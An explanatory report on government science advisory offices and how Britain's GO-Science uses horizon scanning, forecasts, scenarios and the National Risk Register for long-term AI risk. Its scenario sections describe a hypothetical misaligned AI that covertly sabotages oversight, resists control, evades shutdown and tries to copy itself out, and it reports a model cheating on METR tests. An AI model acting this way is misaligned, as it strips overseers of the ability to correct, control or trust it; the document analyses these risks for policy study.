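# Government science and technology advisory offices and long-term AI risk

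## What is a government science and technology advisory office, and what can it do?

A government science and technology advisory office is a public body that informs decisions about science and technology but does not make them. Examples include Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in the United States. Most of their work is on familiar subjects such as floods, vaccines, energy and research budgets. Over the past decade or so, they have also had to advise on artificial intelligence, including the possibility that it causes catastrophic harm.

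Scientists advised governments before these offices existed. Frederick Lindemann advised Winston Churchill during the Second World War and divided opinion across Whitehall, according to *Government chief scientific adviser*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. In the mid-1960s the prime minister Harold Wilson appointed the zoologist Solly Zuckerman as the first scientific adviser to the whole British government. Congress created OSTP in 1976 to provide a permanent source of such advice inside the White House, as Blevins and Roan (2023) explain in *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, a briefing for US legislators.

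### The kinds of office

The offices differ in whom they serve, who works in them, and whether they may raise a subject that nobody asked about.

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) serves the prime minister and the Cabinet. Its head, the chief scientific adviser, is usually a leading scientist from outside government, supported by civil servants. Angela McLean, the adviser since April 2023, is a mathematical biologist from Oxford. Under the March 2025 *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their Officials*, the adviser gives both "proactive and demand-led" advice, so McLean can raise issues without being asked. The office is operationally independent, according to its *About us* page, and belongs to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade only for administrative purposes.

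OSTP advises the president, coordinates science policy across federal agencies and helps shape their research budgets. Its staff is small, so it borrows people from other agencies and brings in fellows and temporary appointees from outside government. The U.S. Code requires its director to seek coherent approaches to "critical and emerging" problems, which amounts to a legal duty to look ahead. But every president reorganizes the office. It had three divisions in Donald Trump's first term and six teams under Joe Biden, and Blevins and Roan note that its influence varies from one administration to the next. The British post has no statutory basis, but its holder probably has more room to disagree than an OSTP director, who is chosen by the president.

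The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is a panel of people from outside government who keep their own jobs and meet to advise the president. OSTP oversees it. Britain's counterpart is the Council for Science and Technology. According to its *CST ways of working 2024* (2024), the council advises the prime minister on matters that cut across departments. The prime minister appoints its members, apart from a few who sit by virtue of another office, including the chief scientific adviser, who serves as co-chair. Under the council's rules, the co-chair's duties include advising members on the "likely government reaction" to what they propose. This can help the council get its advice heard, but it can also lead members to soften unwelcome advice before they give it.

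A foresight unit, such as the one in GO-Science, does horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of change that may later matter to policy. It also writes scenarios for testing policies against possible futures. The GO-Science unit mostly serves other officials, by training them and running a network of more than 600 people who do similar work. It is less clear how far its work reaches ministers. At a hearing of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Government Chief Scientific Adviser and departmental Chief Scientific Advisers* (2025), the MP Emily Darlington asked how far the results of horizon scanning come together at Cabinet level. McLean answered that ministers would be aware that their departments have foresight units, but this does not show that ministers use what the units produce.

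Parliamentary offices write technology assessments for legislators, which are studies of a technology's likely effects and of the policy options. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology in London serves members of both Houses, whatever their party, and takes graduate students on three-month placements. These offices don't work for ministers, who cannot veto a subject they dislike. But a legislature can close its own office, as the US Congress did with its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

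The newest kind is the technical institute. The staff of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) test AI models themselves instead of relying on other people's research. The institute has also had direct access to the Prime Minister through Jade Leung, who was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI until the end of September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

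### What the British chief scientific adviser can do

Formally, the adviser has excellent access. The post ranks with the permanent secretaries, the civil servants who run departments, and its holder reports to the Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant. How often the adviser meets the prime minister depends on the prime minister and on events. According to the Institute for Government, David King saw Tony Blair at least once a day for six weeks during the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic.

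McLean had a quieter start. Three months into the job, she appeared before the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*The work of the Government Chief Scientific Adviser*, 2023), where an MP asked how much time she had spent with Rishi Sunak. She had attended Cabinet for an early discussion of AI, and Sunak had come to a meeting of the Council for Science and Technology, but she had spent no time alone with him. She was, however, speaking to the officials in charge of AI policy "close on daily". It isn't obvious which kind of contact matters more, since officials settle much policy before a minister sees it.

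The chief scientific adviser also competes with others who advise the government on AI. The prime minister has a separate AI adviser, although Leung, who held that post, does not yet have a successor. In July 2026, Patrick Vallance, McLean's predecessor as chief scientific adviser, became chair of the government's AI Taskforce (Civil Service World, *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*, 2026).

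McLean is also part of a network of *Chief Scientific Advisers*. The government lists 23 posts besides hers, in bodies ranging from the Treasury to the Met Office. The advisers typically come from universities or industry and work for the government at least four days a week. McLean meets them every week and sits on the panels that choose them, but each reports to their own department, with what she called a "dotted line" to her. A department may also decide not to have an adviser. The advisers' access to ministers varies as much as McLean's does. When the House of Commons committee asked in January 2025, the health adviser, Lucy Chappell, had seen her Secretary of State the week before. Tamsin Mather, who had been covering half of the defence post since October, had not met a minister or asked to meet one.

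Some departmental advisers control money as well as giving advice. The defence adviser manages a research budget of about £500 million. Mather also told the MPs that the defence adviser and an expert committee had "stood down" the purchase of Morpheus, an army communications system, because it was not going to deliver what the forces needed. McLean's office, GO-Science, has no comparable budget or power over purchases. It does not make research policy or carry out operational science, as its then director, Stuart Wainwright (2023), explained in a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, and it does not control how departments use their scientists.

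The most tangible power is to call a meeting. When ministers convene COBR, the government's crisis committee, the chief scientific adviser usually chairs the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a panel whose members change with the emergency. GO-Science may have to assemble it within four to six hours. The adviser can also call a precautionary SAGE before COBR has met. Vallance did so on 22 January 2020. He had assigned a team on 3 January to monitor the outbreak in Wuhan.

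Wainwright listed ten earlier activations, from 2009 onwards, each of which came after something had already happened. They covered swine flu, volcanic ash, the Fukushima nuclear accident, winter floods, two Ebola outbreaks, an earthquake in Nepal, the Salisbury poisonings, Zika and a damaged reservoir dam.

The adviser cannot make the government's decisions. Greg Clark, who chaired the 2023 House of Commons committee hearing, suggested that it would be odd for the government to publish a position on AI regulation that its chief scientific adviser had no confidence in. "I can advise them. They get to say what they want to say," McLean told the committee. Clark then asked whether she would be open about advice that ministers had ignored. She agreed that the public interest was "a very important consideration", but did not promise to be open about such advice. The *Principles of scientific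 advice to government* set out a formal route for disputes. Departmental advisers can take a serious concern to the chief scientific adviser, and ministers can take theirs to the chief scientific adviser and the science minister. But this route is for breaches of the principles, and a minister who properly hears advice and then rejects it has not necessarily breached them.

### Long-term AI risk and transformative AI

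Long-term AI risk is the possibility that much more capable AI causes catastrophic or irreversible harm, including through loss of human control. Examples include a pandemic engineered by someone who could not have made it without AI, and AI systems that act against their operators' wishes and can no longer be shut down. "Long-term" does not specify when the harm would happen. In 2023 Clark raised with McLean a remark by Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's advisers, that the models available in two years could pose threats that would kill many people.

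Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. The idea overlaps with catastrophic AI risk, but a transformation could go well, and a system might be able to cause a catastrophe even if it is highly capable in only one field, such as biology.

An office like GO-Science is in several ways badly placed to deal with long-term AI risk. It usually asks people who have measured something what they found, but nobody can measure a system that does not exist yet. Speaking about policy questions in general, McLean told the House of Commons committee in 2025, "If you do not have the data, there is no workaround." Ministers may also have no reason to convene COBR for a danger that builds slowly, in which case the adviser's emergency arrangements go unused unless the adviser activates them alone.

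Expertise is another difficulty. Many chief scientific advisers have come from medicine, and the companies that build the newest AI models have much of the detailed knowledge about them. Even their knowledge is limited. McLean remarked in 2023 that the builders were surprised by how capable their models had turned out to be.

No department is obviously responsible for long-term AI risk. Those covering defence, policing, health, science and the economy each deal with some aspect of AI, and each can reasonably assume that another is responsible for the worst case. GO-Science cannot take on the risk either, because it is not the lead department for any risk in the government's national risk assessment.

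Some of the same features also help the office. McLean's rule is that GO-Science should step in when a matter is "deeply pertinent to more than one Department at a time", and AI plainly is. Chief scientific advisers can also outlast ministers; Vallance served five years under four prime ministers. Advisers can also deliberately look for strange ideas. In 2023 McLean asked the chairs of departmental science councils to pass on whatever worried their individual members, without seeking consensus, because in ordinary filtering "the really weird stuff gets averaged out". This approach suits a risk that few specialists take seriously at first, but it can only help with AI if someone raises it.

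### Policy attention, and how issues get it

Policy attention is what a government talks about, assigns staff and money to, and decides on. Those are three levels, in rising order of strength:

1. **Mention.** Ministers or officials discuss the subject. The Cabinet's conversation about AI in spring 2023 is an example.
2. **Staff or money.** Somebody now has the subject as their job. AISI is an example, and so, on a small scale, was the team that began watching Wuhan in January 2020.
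3. **Decision.** The government makes a choice that changes what it or others must do, by passing a law, say, or by cancelling a purchase like Morpheus.

A government can pay a team to study a danger for years without changing anything else. It is therefore useful to distinguish setting up a team from making a decision, even though setting up a team is a decision in the everyday sense.

The best-known account of how subjects get onto the agenda is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in and around Washington. Kingdon, an American political scientist, described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should fix, often because an indicator changes or a disaster strikes. In the policy stream, specialists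 work out proposals, often years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, public mood and pressure from organised interests. An issue has its best chance when the three streams meet, which Kingdon called a policy window. Windows tend to be short, and someone with a proposal ready has to push it through.

Kingdon also found that presidents, their senior appointees and prominent members of Congress did most to set the agenda, while academics, career officials and other specialists had more effect on which options were considered. If the same holds for AI, science advisers should matter most after a politician has already decided to care about the issue, and should have a hard time making a politician care. A clear case of an advisory office putting long-term AI risk on the agenda when nobody senior wanted it there would count against Kingdon's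 pattern.

### Three tests of influence

Policy often changes around the time advice is given, but this doesn't show that the advice caused the change. Three questions help to check whether it did.

An adviser can be credited with a policy change only if the advice came first. The British government published its White Paper on AI regulation at the end of March 2023. McLean took up her post on 1 April and told MPs that she had no input into the White Paper, so it can't be counted as her influence, though her predecessor may have contributed to it.

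*Is there a documented path from the advice to the decision?* Minutes, testimony, a citation in the government's response, or a recommendation that reappears in a budget would be enough. For Morpheus, the evidence is Mather's testimony, which is decent evidence, although Mather held the post that is credited.

A policy change that follows an office's advice may have other causes. A purchase that was not going to deliver what the army needed might have fallen through without any scientist's help. The other explanations are even stronger for AI policy, which can also change because of new models, company lobbying, other governments' actions, or a prime minister's own interests.

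A claim that an office influenced a decision is very hard to defend if its advice came after the decision was made. A missing paper trail is weaker evidence against the claim, because advisers do much of their work in private conversation and some of it under secrecy rules. Without records, the office may still have had influence, but outsiders have no good way to tell.

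## How do these offices look for technologies that may matter years from now?

Foresight teams mainly use horizon scanning, repeated expert surveys, trend indicators, forecasting tournaments and scenarios. Scanning turns up subjects that nobody has asked about yet. Surveys and tournaments produce dates and probabilities, indicators show how fast a technology is developing, and scenarios let officials test a plan against several possible futures. GO-Science's main foresight work on AI is a set of scenarios that it wrote in 2023 and rewrote in 2026.

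### Horizon scanning and expert surveys

To scan the horizon, staff read journals, patents, funding announcements and trade news, and ask people in laboratories and companies what has surprised them lately. They write a few lines about each sign, group the ones that seem related, judge how much each group could matter and to whom, and pass the most important groups to the relevant policy teams. Sorting is the hardest part. Staff have to discard enough to hand over something useful, but if they keep only what several people already believe, they will miss an occasional early sign, which is the averaging-out that McLean wanted to avoid.

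A scan can establish that something is happening, but not how far it will go. Anyone scanning in 2020 would have noticed OpenAI's new language model, GPT-3, but its release gave little idea of what its successors would do by 2023. Secrecy makes progress harder to predict. In the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), a background paper for that year's AI Safety Summit, GO-Science noted that people outside the AI companies struggle with the pace of change, undisclosed training data and a shortage of good tests.

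The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is a more structured way of asking experts. An organiser puts the same question to every member of a panel, and each answers alone and gives reasons. The organiser then sends everyone an anonymous summary, typically the median answer, the spread, and the arguments for the highest and lowest answers. The panel answers again, and the process repeats until the answers stop changing. Anonymity makes panellists less likely to defer to a famous colleague. However, if the answers converge, readers can't tell from the final numbers whether the panel learnt something or the members with outlying views got tired of defending them.

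Expert forecasts about AI can vary so widely that their median means little. When GO-Science consulted experts in 2023 (in interviews and workshops, not a Delphi), their dates for the first artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. An organiser can still calculate a median by counting "never" as a very late date, but a minister who hears only the median will miss the disagreement. GO-Science also warned that past surveys used different questions and definitions, and that some had small or unrepresentative samples.

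### Trend indicators and forecasting tournaments

A trend indicator tracks a technology through repeated measurements instead of opinion. The best-known one for AI comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then estimates how long a task can take people before a model's success rate falls to about half, and calls this length the model's time horizon. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a horizon of *H* today becomes *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months, so small differences in *d* greatly change projections several years ahead.

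GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the second edition of its scenarios, supports two different growth rates for AI's time horizon, and a policy team could take either from it. The horizon is the length of task that AI can complete. In the introduction, it rises from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That 180-fold increase is about seven and a half doublings in 23 months, or one roughly every three months. But the evidence annex gives a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's older estimate. The horizon grows a little over threefold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and about fifteenfold if it doubles roughly every three.

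Time horizons are also becoming harder to measure, because few of the test tasks are long enough for the newest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June 2026 METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

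METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Models still do worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So the time horizon is good evidence of rapid progress on work that a computer can check, but weaker evidence about, say, how soon AI could choose its own research directions, which matters more for some of the worst risks.

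Some advisers have preferred a list of milestones to a curve, as the White House did in 2016. Milestones are easier for non-specialists to follow, but they provide little warning if several are reached in the same month.

In a forecasting tournament, many people put probabilities on questions with a fixed closing date and a clear answer, and the organisers score the forecasts afterwards. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. After enough questions, the organisers can tell who forecasts well and give those people's forecasts more weight.

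Forecasting works well for questions that can be settled within a year or two. An office could ask whether a model will complete a month-long software task by a given date, and learn which forecasters were right in time to use the answer. Forecasters get no such feedback on a catastrophe in 2045, and they could never be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction. The UK government paper also concluded that quantitative forecasts often overestimate or underestimate technological progress, and that they may miss, for example, what people could achieve by combining several AI systems.

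### How GO-Science built the 2023 scenarios

Scenarios suit uncertainties that affect one another so much that forecasting each one separately would not help. GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government for its first set of scenarios, and described the method in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025).

The team began with desk research and workshops, which produced 27 smaller uncertainties, and grouped these into five big ones:

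- how capable AI becomes
- who owns it and can get access to it
- how safe it is
- how much people use it
- whether countries cooperate

For each, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For capability, for example, the low extreme was gradual improvement in systems that respond to prompts, and the high extreme was an early general intelligence that improves itself and can set its own goals.

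Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 possible futures. GO-Science narrowed these down using morphological analysis, which means checking every pair of outcomes and removing the futures that contain a pair that makes no sense together. In a hypothetical case, if the team had decided that very unsafe AI could not also be very widely used, that would have removed eight futures, because the other three uncertainties could each go either way. The checks left 13 futures. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting, and the team wrote a story for each.

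The five were:

- **Unpredictable Advanced AI**, in which anyone can download highly capable AI agents, and both misuse and accidents follow.
- **AI Disrupts the Workforce**, in which technology firms deploy capable but narrow systems and the public turns against them.
- **AI "Wild West"**, in which many actors, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems and tools for malicious use multiply.
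- **Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge**, in which one system in wide use may have become too general for anyone to test fully.
- **AI Disappoints**, in which progress slows and investors look elsewhere.

The vote was for variety, so the number of dangerous futures among the five is not evidence of how likely danger is. The pairwise checks remove combinations that experts find implausible, but an office worried about surprises might want to keep one or two of those. GO-Science had the scenarios reviewed "swiftly" for the summit in November 2023, and warned that it might have missed some evidence or perspectives.

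Canada has done work similar to Britain's. Its Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and Cabinet, co-hosted a workshop on AI and national security that also used five scenarios to 2030, according to the AI Safety Gov Tracker's *AI and National Security*.

### The 2026 edition

GO-Science worked with AISI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on the new edition, which it published on 15 June 2026. It kept the basic framework but made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty, because the first edition had mixed up how widely people use AI with what AI does to their jobs. Peer reviewers had asked for adjustments of this kind. The reviewers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, so the office had at least some access to people who build the newest models.

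The scenarios now follow three capability paths. By 2030, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks on the slow path, matches most people at most cognitive tasks on the middle path, and outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks on the fast path. GO-Science scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty, with 1 and 5 marking the ends of the range it considers plausible for 2030.

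| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | None (new) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
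| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score can describe a bad outcome. For example, a 5 for labour displacement means that AI replaces large numbers of workers. The scores also aren't very precise. GO-Science gives the Slow Burn scenario a 2 for access in its list of changes since 2023, but a 3 in the scenario itself.

The slow path has two versions. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, defences mostly keep up with attackers, and companies give AI little autonomy. In Open Frontier, progress also slows, but models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best private ones, and criminals and hostile states heavily use these downloadable models.

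The middle path also has two scenarios. In both, AI can automate most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, humans supervise most tasks, the labour market is stable and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, unemployment is at recession levels and most of the profits go overseas.

### Take-Off

In Take-Off, the fast path, AI companies automate their own research. This sets off recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. From 2029, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and do decades of scientific work in years, which is why Take-Off is rated 5 for capability.

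Access scores 2. The leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the US government, which gets each new system first. Close allies, including Britain, get limited access some months later, and the public waits longer. China has nationalised its AI sector and is close behind.

Security scores 1, the lowest possible, because the leading system is misaligned. During training, it picked up goals its operators did not intend, and nobody noticed. These goals include resisting human control and gaining influence, and the system covertly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it has tried to copy itself to an outside server. But each incident looks isolated, each fix seems to work, and the system's reasoning has become too opaque for people to check. Those who raise concerns lose the argument because nobody wants to fall behind in the race.

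Adoption scores 4. The economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom, and organisations rush to put AI into critical systems, though a shortage of computing power slows them somewhat. Labour displacement scores 5. Unemployment rises above recession levels, only half of the people replaced by AI find new work, and the remaining managers mostly rubber-stamp recommendations they struggle to understand. Cooperation scores 1, with an arms race as tense as the Cold War and Britain unable to compete. Looking ahead to 2040, GO-Science adds that AI systems might take extreme measures to keep or extend their power, which "in the most extreme case" could threaten human existence.

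Users of the scenarios are meant to ask what they would monitor to tell which future was coming. This is hard for the Take-Off scenario because the obvious measures would be reassuring. Incidents would seem isolated, and test results might look fine if the system was deceiving its testers. Officials might learn more from what people do, such as how many critical systems they hand over to AI and whether anyone still delays a launch for safety reasons.

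GO-Science describes loss of control in its Open Frontier scenario as well as in Take-Off. Capability scores only 1 in Open Frontier, but operators still occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown. So even an official who doubts that AI will ever surpass human experts has a reason to plan for loss of control. This is easy to miss because GO-Science puts the misaligned system in the headline of only one scenario.

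The set has no scenario in which AI is extremely capable and reasonably safe. The 2023 edition came close with Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, which scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety, but GO-Science merged it into Take-Off and cut the safety score to 1. A department can now test a plan against superhuman AI only in a scenario that also includes a misaligned system and an arms race. If the plan fails, the department will struggle to tell which of the three was responsible.

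### UK policy and the missing good future

Both editions leave out any new action by the British government, because if a scenario already contained a licensing law, for example, officials could not use it to find out whether they needed one. GO-Science acknowledged in the first edition that it was implausible to imagine the government doing nothing before 2030.

In 2023 this led GO-Science to leave out good futures as well. Most of the experts thought that AI would need policy intervention to go well, so a scenario without intervention was unlikely to be benign. The first edition included a short vision of a positive future, but not as one of the five scenarios. This choice may have affected a small public engagement exercise that GO-Science commissioned around the scenarios. Participants put safety above capability and found risks easier to picture than opportunities. They might have said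 so anyway, but they had just been discussing five futures chosen to be difficult.

The second edition adds a scenario called Augmented Growth, which GO-Science included for "a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities". This makes the set more useful to a department that wants to plan for success, but the scenario fits badly with the rule about British policy. AI is mostly secure in Augmented Growth because allies, including the EU and the Five Eyes countries, have agreed on international safety standards. Britain is one of the Five Eyes, so the good outcome seems to rely on the kind of government action that the scenarios are supposed to exclude.

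To add the new scenario and keep the number at five, GO-Science merged the two most advanced futures from 2023, so only one scenario now has top capability, down from two. It made this change after three years in which, by its own account, AI had advanced dramatically. Even so, one of the new edition's main findings is that without government intervention AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms".

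### Should scenarios come with probabilities?

GO-Science gives no likelihoods for the five scenarios and calls such estimates "outside the scope" of its work. It argues that this kind of uncertainty, unlike ordinary risk, does not go away when someone collects more data or calculates a probability.

There are better arguments for not giving the scenarios probabilities. The scenarios overlap, and GO-Science expects the real future to combine parts of several, so their probabilities would not add up to 100 per cent. Each scenario also contains many details, and every added detail makes it less likely. If each of a scenario's six scores had an even chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all six were right would be 1 in 64, or under 2 per cent. A minister who heard that figure for Take-Off might stop worrying about misaligned AI, even though it could appear in many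 futures that differ from Take-Off in some other way. The scenarios also assume no new British policy, so any probability would apply only to a world that GO-Science does not expect.

But ministers need some idea of the odds to decide how much to spend. Suppose a safeguard costs £100 million and would halve the chance of a £50 billion disaster. It is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above 0.4 per cent, and a scenario doesn't help anyone judge whether it is. When an office gives no odds, its readers supply their own, usually without saying so. Some will treat all five futures as equally likely, and others will ignore the one that sounds like science fiction. Vivid detail can also make a story seem more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

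Leaving out probabilities also makes it hard to learn from mistakes, because nobody can score a scenario in 2030 as they could a forecast. GO-Science still had to judge likelihood when it decided which futures were plausible enough to include, and it renamed the "AI Disappoints" scenario partly because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively.

The strong case against assigning probabilities to whole scenarios applies only weakly to their parts. The three capability paths overlap much less than the five scenarios do, so experts could put a probability on each path. They could also forecast single events, such as a model first completing a month-long software task, and update the forecasts every few months. GO-Science could publish these estimates, with the full range of opinion, alongside the unchanged scenarios.

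### From 2023 to April 2025

Short versions of the first five scenarios came out on 25 October 2023 in the background paper for the summit, where GO-Science promised a fuller report "shortly". That report has January 2024 on its cover, but according to the update history of DSIT's *Frontier AI* (2023), the government did not publish it until 28 April 2025, 18 months after the short versions.

On a smooth curve between GO-Science's two task-length figures, AI's time horizon rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to about an hour and a quarter in April 2025, when the report appeared. The 2026 edition was produced much faster, but its latest figure, 12 hours, was four months old at publication. On the same curve, the time horizon would already have risen to around 30 hours.

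How much the delay matters depends on how the scenarios are used. GO-Science describes the world of 2030 rather than the latest models, partly so that the scenarios stay useful for longer. Officials may also have had the full text before the public did. The delay probably hurt people outside government most, such as MPs, local councils and researchers, who had only the short versions and could not examine the full reasoning.

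The low end of the range proved the least accurate. In 2023, the lowest outcome GO-Science considered plausible for 2030 was AI that still worked by "call and response". By June 2026 it was describing AI systems as increasingly autonomous agents, which ruled out the low end of its first capability scale four years before 2030.

The second edition is becoming outdated in the same way. On its slow path, AI in 2030 completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best models could already finish tasks that take about a working week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. On the middle path, AI in 2030 completes tasks that take a month or longer. A month is about two doublings from a week, so if the trend holds, AI will be able to complete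 month-long software tasks around the middle of 2027.

The whole middle path will not necessarily arrive three years early. METR's figure is based on a 50% success rate, and the middle path also requires AI to match ordinary people at most other cognitive work. GO-Science also warns against extrapolating from one benchmark. But a department that expects the middle path in 2030 may be working to the wrong date, at least for software and cybersecurity. Checking the capability scale every year would catch this and take much less work than a new edition.

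### Who has used the scenarios?

GO-Science says that departments have used the scenarios widely and that they are "in regular demand". This may well be true, but GO-Science produced the scenarios itself and gives no count of users or list of policies that changed. Thirteen departments and other government bodies, including the Treasury, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, helped to make the 2026 edition by taking part in workshops, but this does not show that they used the scenarios afterwards.

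Two officials at the Department of Health and Social Care describe one use in some detail in a case study for the 2026 edition. The department kept GO-Science's framework but assumed high AI capability, because it mainly wanted to know how Britain would deploy and govern advanced AI. It chose three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. It then worked through what each would mean for the health system, social care, patients, staff and equity. To test whether the results were credible, the team interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector, then coded the transcripts and revised the scenarios to match.

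This careful work shows that a department could turn a general set of stories into questions about its own services. It counts as policy attention at the level of staff and money, because officials spent time on it. The case study does not identify a decision that changed as a result. It also isn't evidence that anyone used the first edition, because Augmented Growth first appeared in the second.

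When the department chose its scenarios, it took high capability as given. In effect, it assigned zero probability to the slow path, though GO-Science had offered no odds that would justify this. Dropping Slow Burn was perhaps reasonable, given how quickly AI was improving, but dropping Open Frontier is harder to defend. In that scenario, malicious actors could use freely available AI models to do serious harm with dual-use science, including the biology behind new weapons, and the health service would have to treat the victims.

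## Can long-term AI risk be put on a national risk register?

GO-Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios, but the British government publishes likelihoods for floods, cyber attacks and pandemics in the National Risk Register, a list of the emergencies it plans for. Loss of control over AI would probably be likely enough to qualify, at least on one well-known estimate, but it has no scored entry because the register covers only the next few years and each entry requires a specific, well-evidenced worst case.

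### How the register works

The register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026. It covers 95 risks, counting eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

Each risk is assigned to a department or agency, which starts by writing a reasonable worst case, the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. One example, from internal guidance from about 2016 that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, is "Flooding of up to 360,000 properties for up to 14 days."

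The department then estimates the chance of this happening at least once within a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. For an attack, officials weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of the target. They also score the impact on seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and essential services. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) sets out the scales:

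| Score | Likelihood within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The highest score on the impact scale is 5. An accident that killed 1,001 people would score the same for deaths as human extinction, so the register could list an existential risk but could not show how much worse it is than a national power cut.

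Science advisers can challenge an entry, but under the 2016 guidance only departments and agencies could propose one. GO-Science helped ensure that the assessment drew on scientific evidence, and kept the chief scientific adviser briefed. Expert groups reviewed the most cross-cutting risks, and a department could reject their recommendations if it explained why. A cross-government steering group discussed each proposed risk, including whether its consequences differed from those of existing entries. Outside experts still review the risks, but an adviser worried about AI probably has to persuade a department to propose an entry.

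### Ord's estimate on the register's scale

The 2016 guidance also required a hazard to have at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. Later guidance, also published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), set the minimum at 1 in 100,000 in the next year, which is the same annual rate. (The later guidance also gives this as 0.00001 per cent, but the correct figure is 0.001 per cent.) The 2026 guide gives no minimum likelihood in its account of the method, so the old one may no longer apply, but it is still a useful benchmark.

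In 2021 a House of Lords committee held an inquiry into how the government assesses and plans for risks. One witness was Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Three lines of defence*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 1 in 10 over the next 100 years. He meant a disaster from which humanity could never recover, caused by AI whose goals conflict with ours. He described his figures as rough personal estimates.

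If the danger is the same every year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for a century is 0.9, and the chance of avoiding it for five years is 0.9^(5/100), or about 0.995. The risk over the register's five-year period is therefore about 0.5 per cent, or 1 in 190. This is about 100 times the old minimum, and would score 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Even someone who thought Ord's estimate was 100 times too high would put the risk at about the old minimum. The chance of *any* AI disaster with an impact score of 5 must be at least as high, because such disasters include ones that humanity would survive.

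The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the risk is spread evenly over time. Suppose that AI capable of such a catastrophe is ten years away, and that all of Ord's 10 per cent risk falls in the 90 years after that. The five-year risk would then stay at zero for the next five years, before rising to about 0.6 per cent as the period covered by the register came to include the years when such AI exists. Officials would get at most five years' notice, which might be enough to build up a stockpile but probably not to negotiate a treaty.

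An even spread could also understate the risk. If half of Ord's 10 per cent were concentrated in the next ten years, the five-year risk would be about 2.5 per cent, which scores 3.

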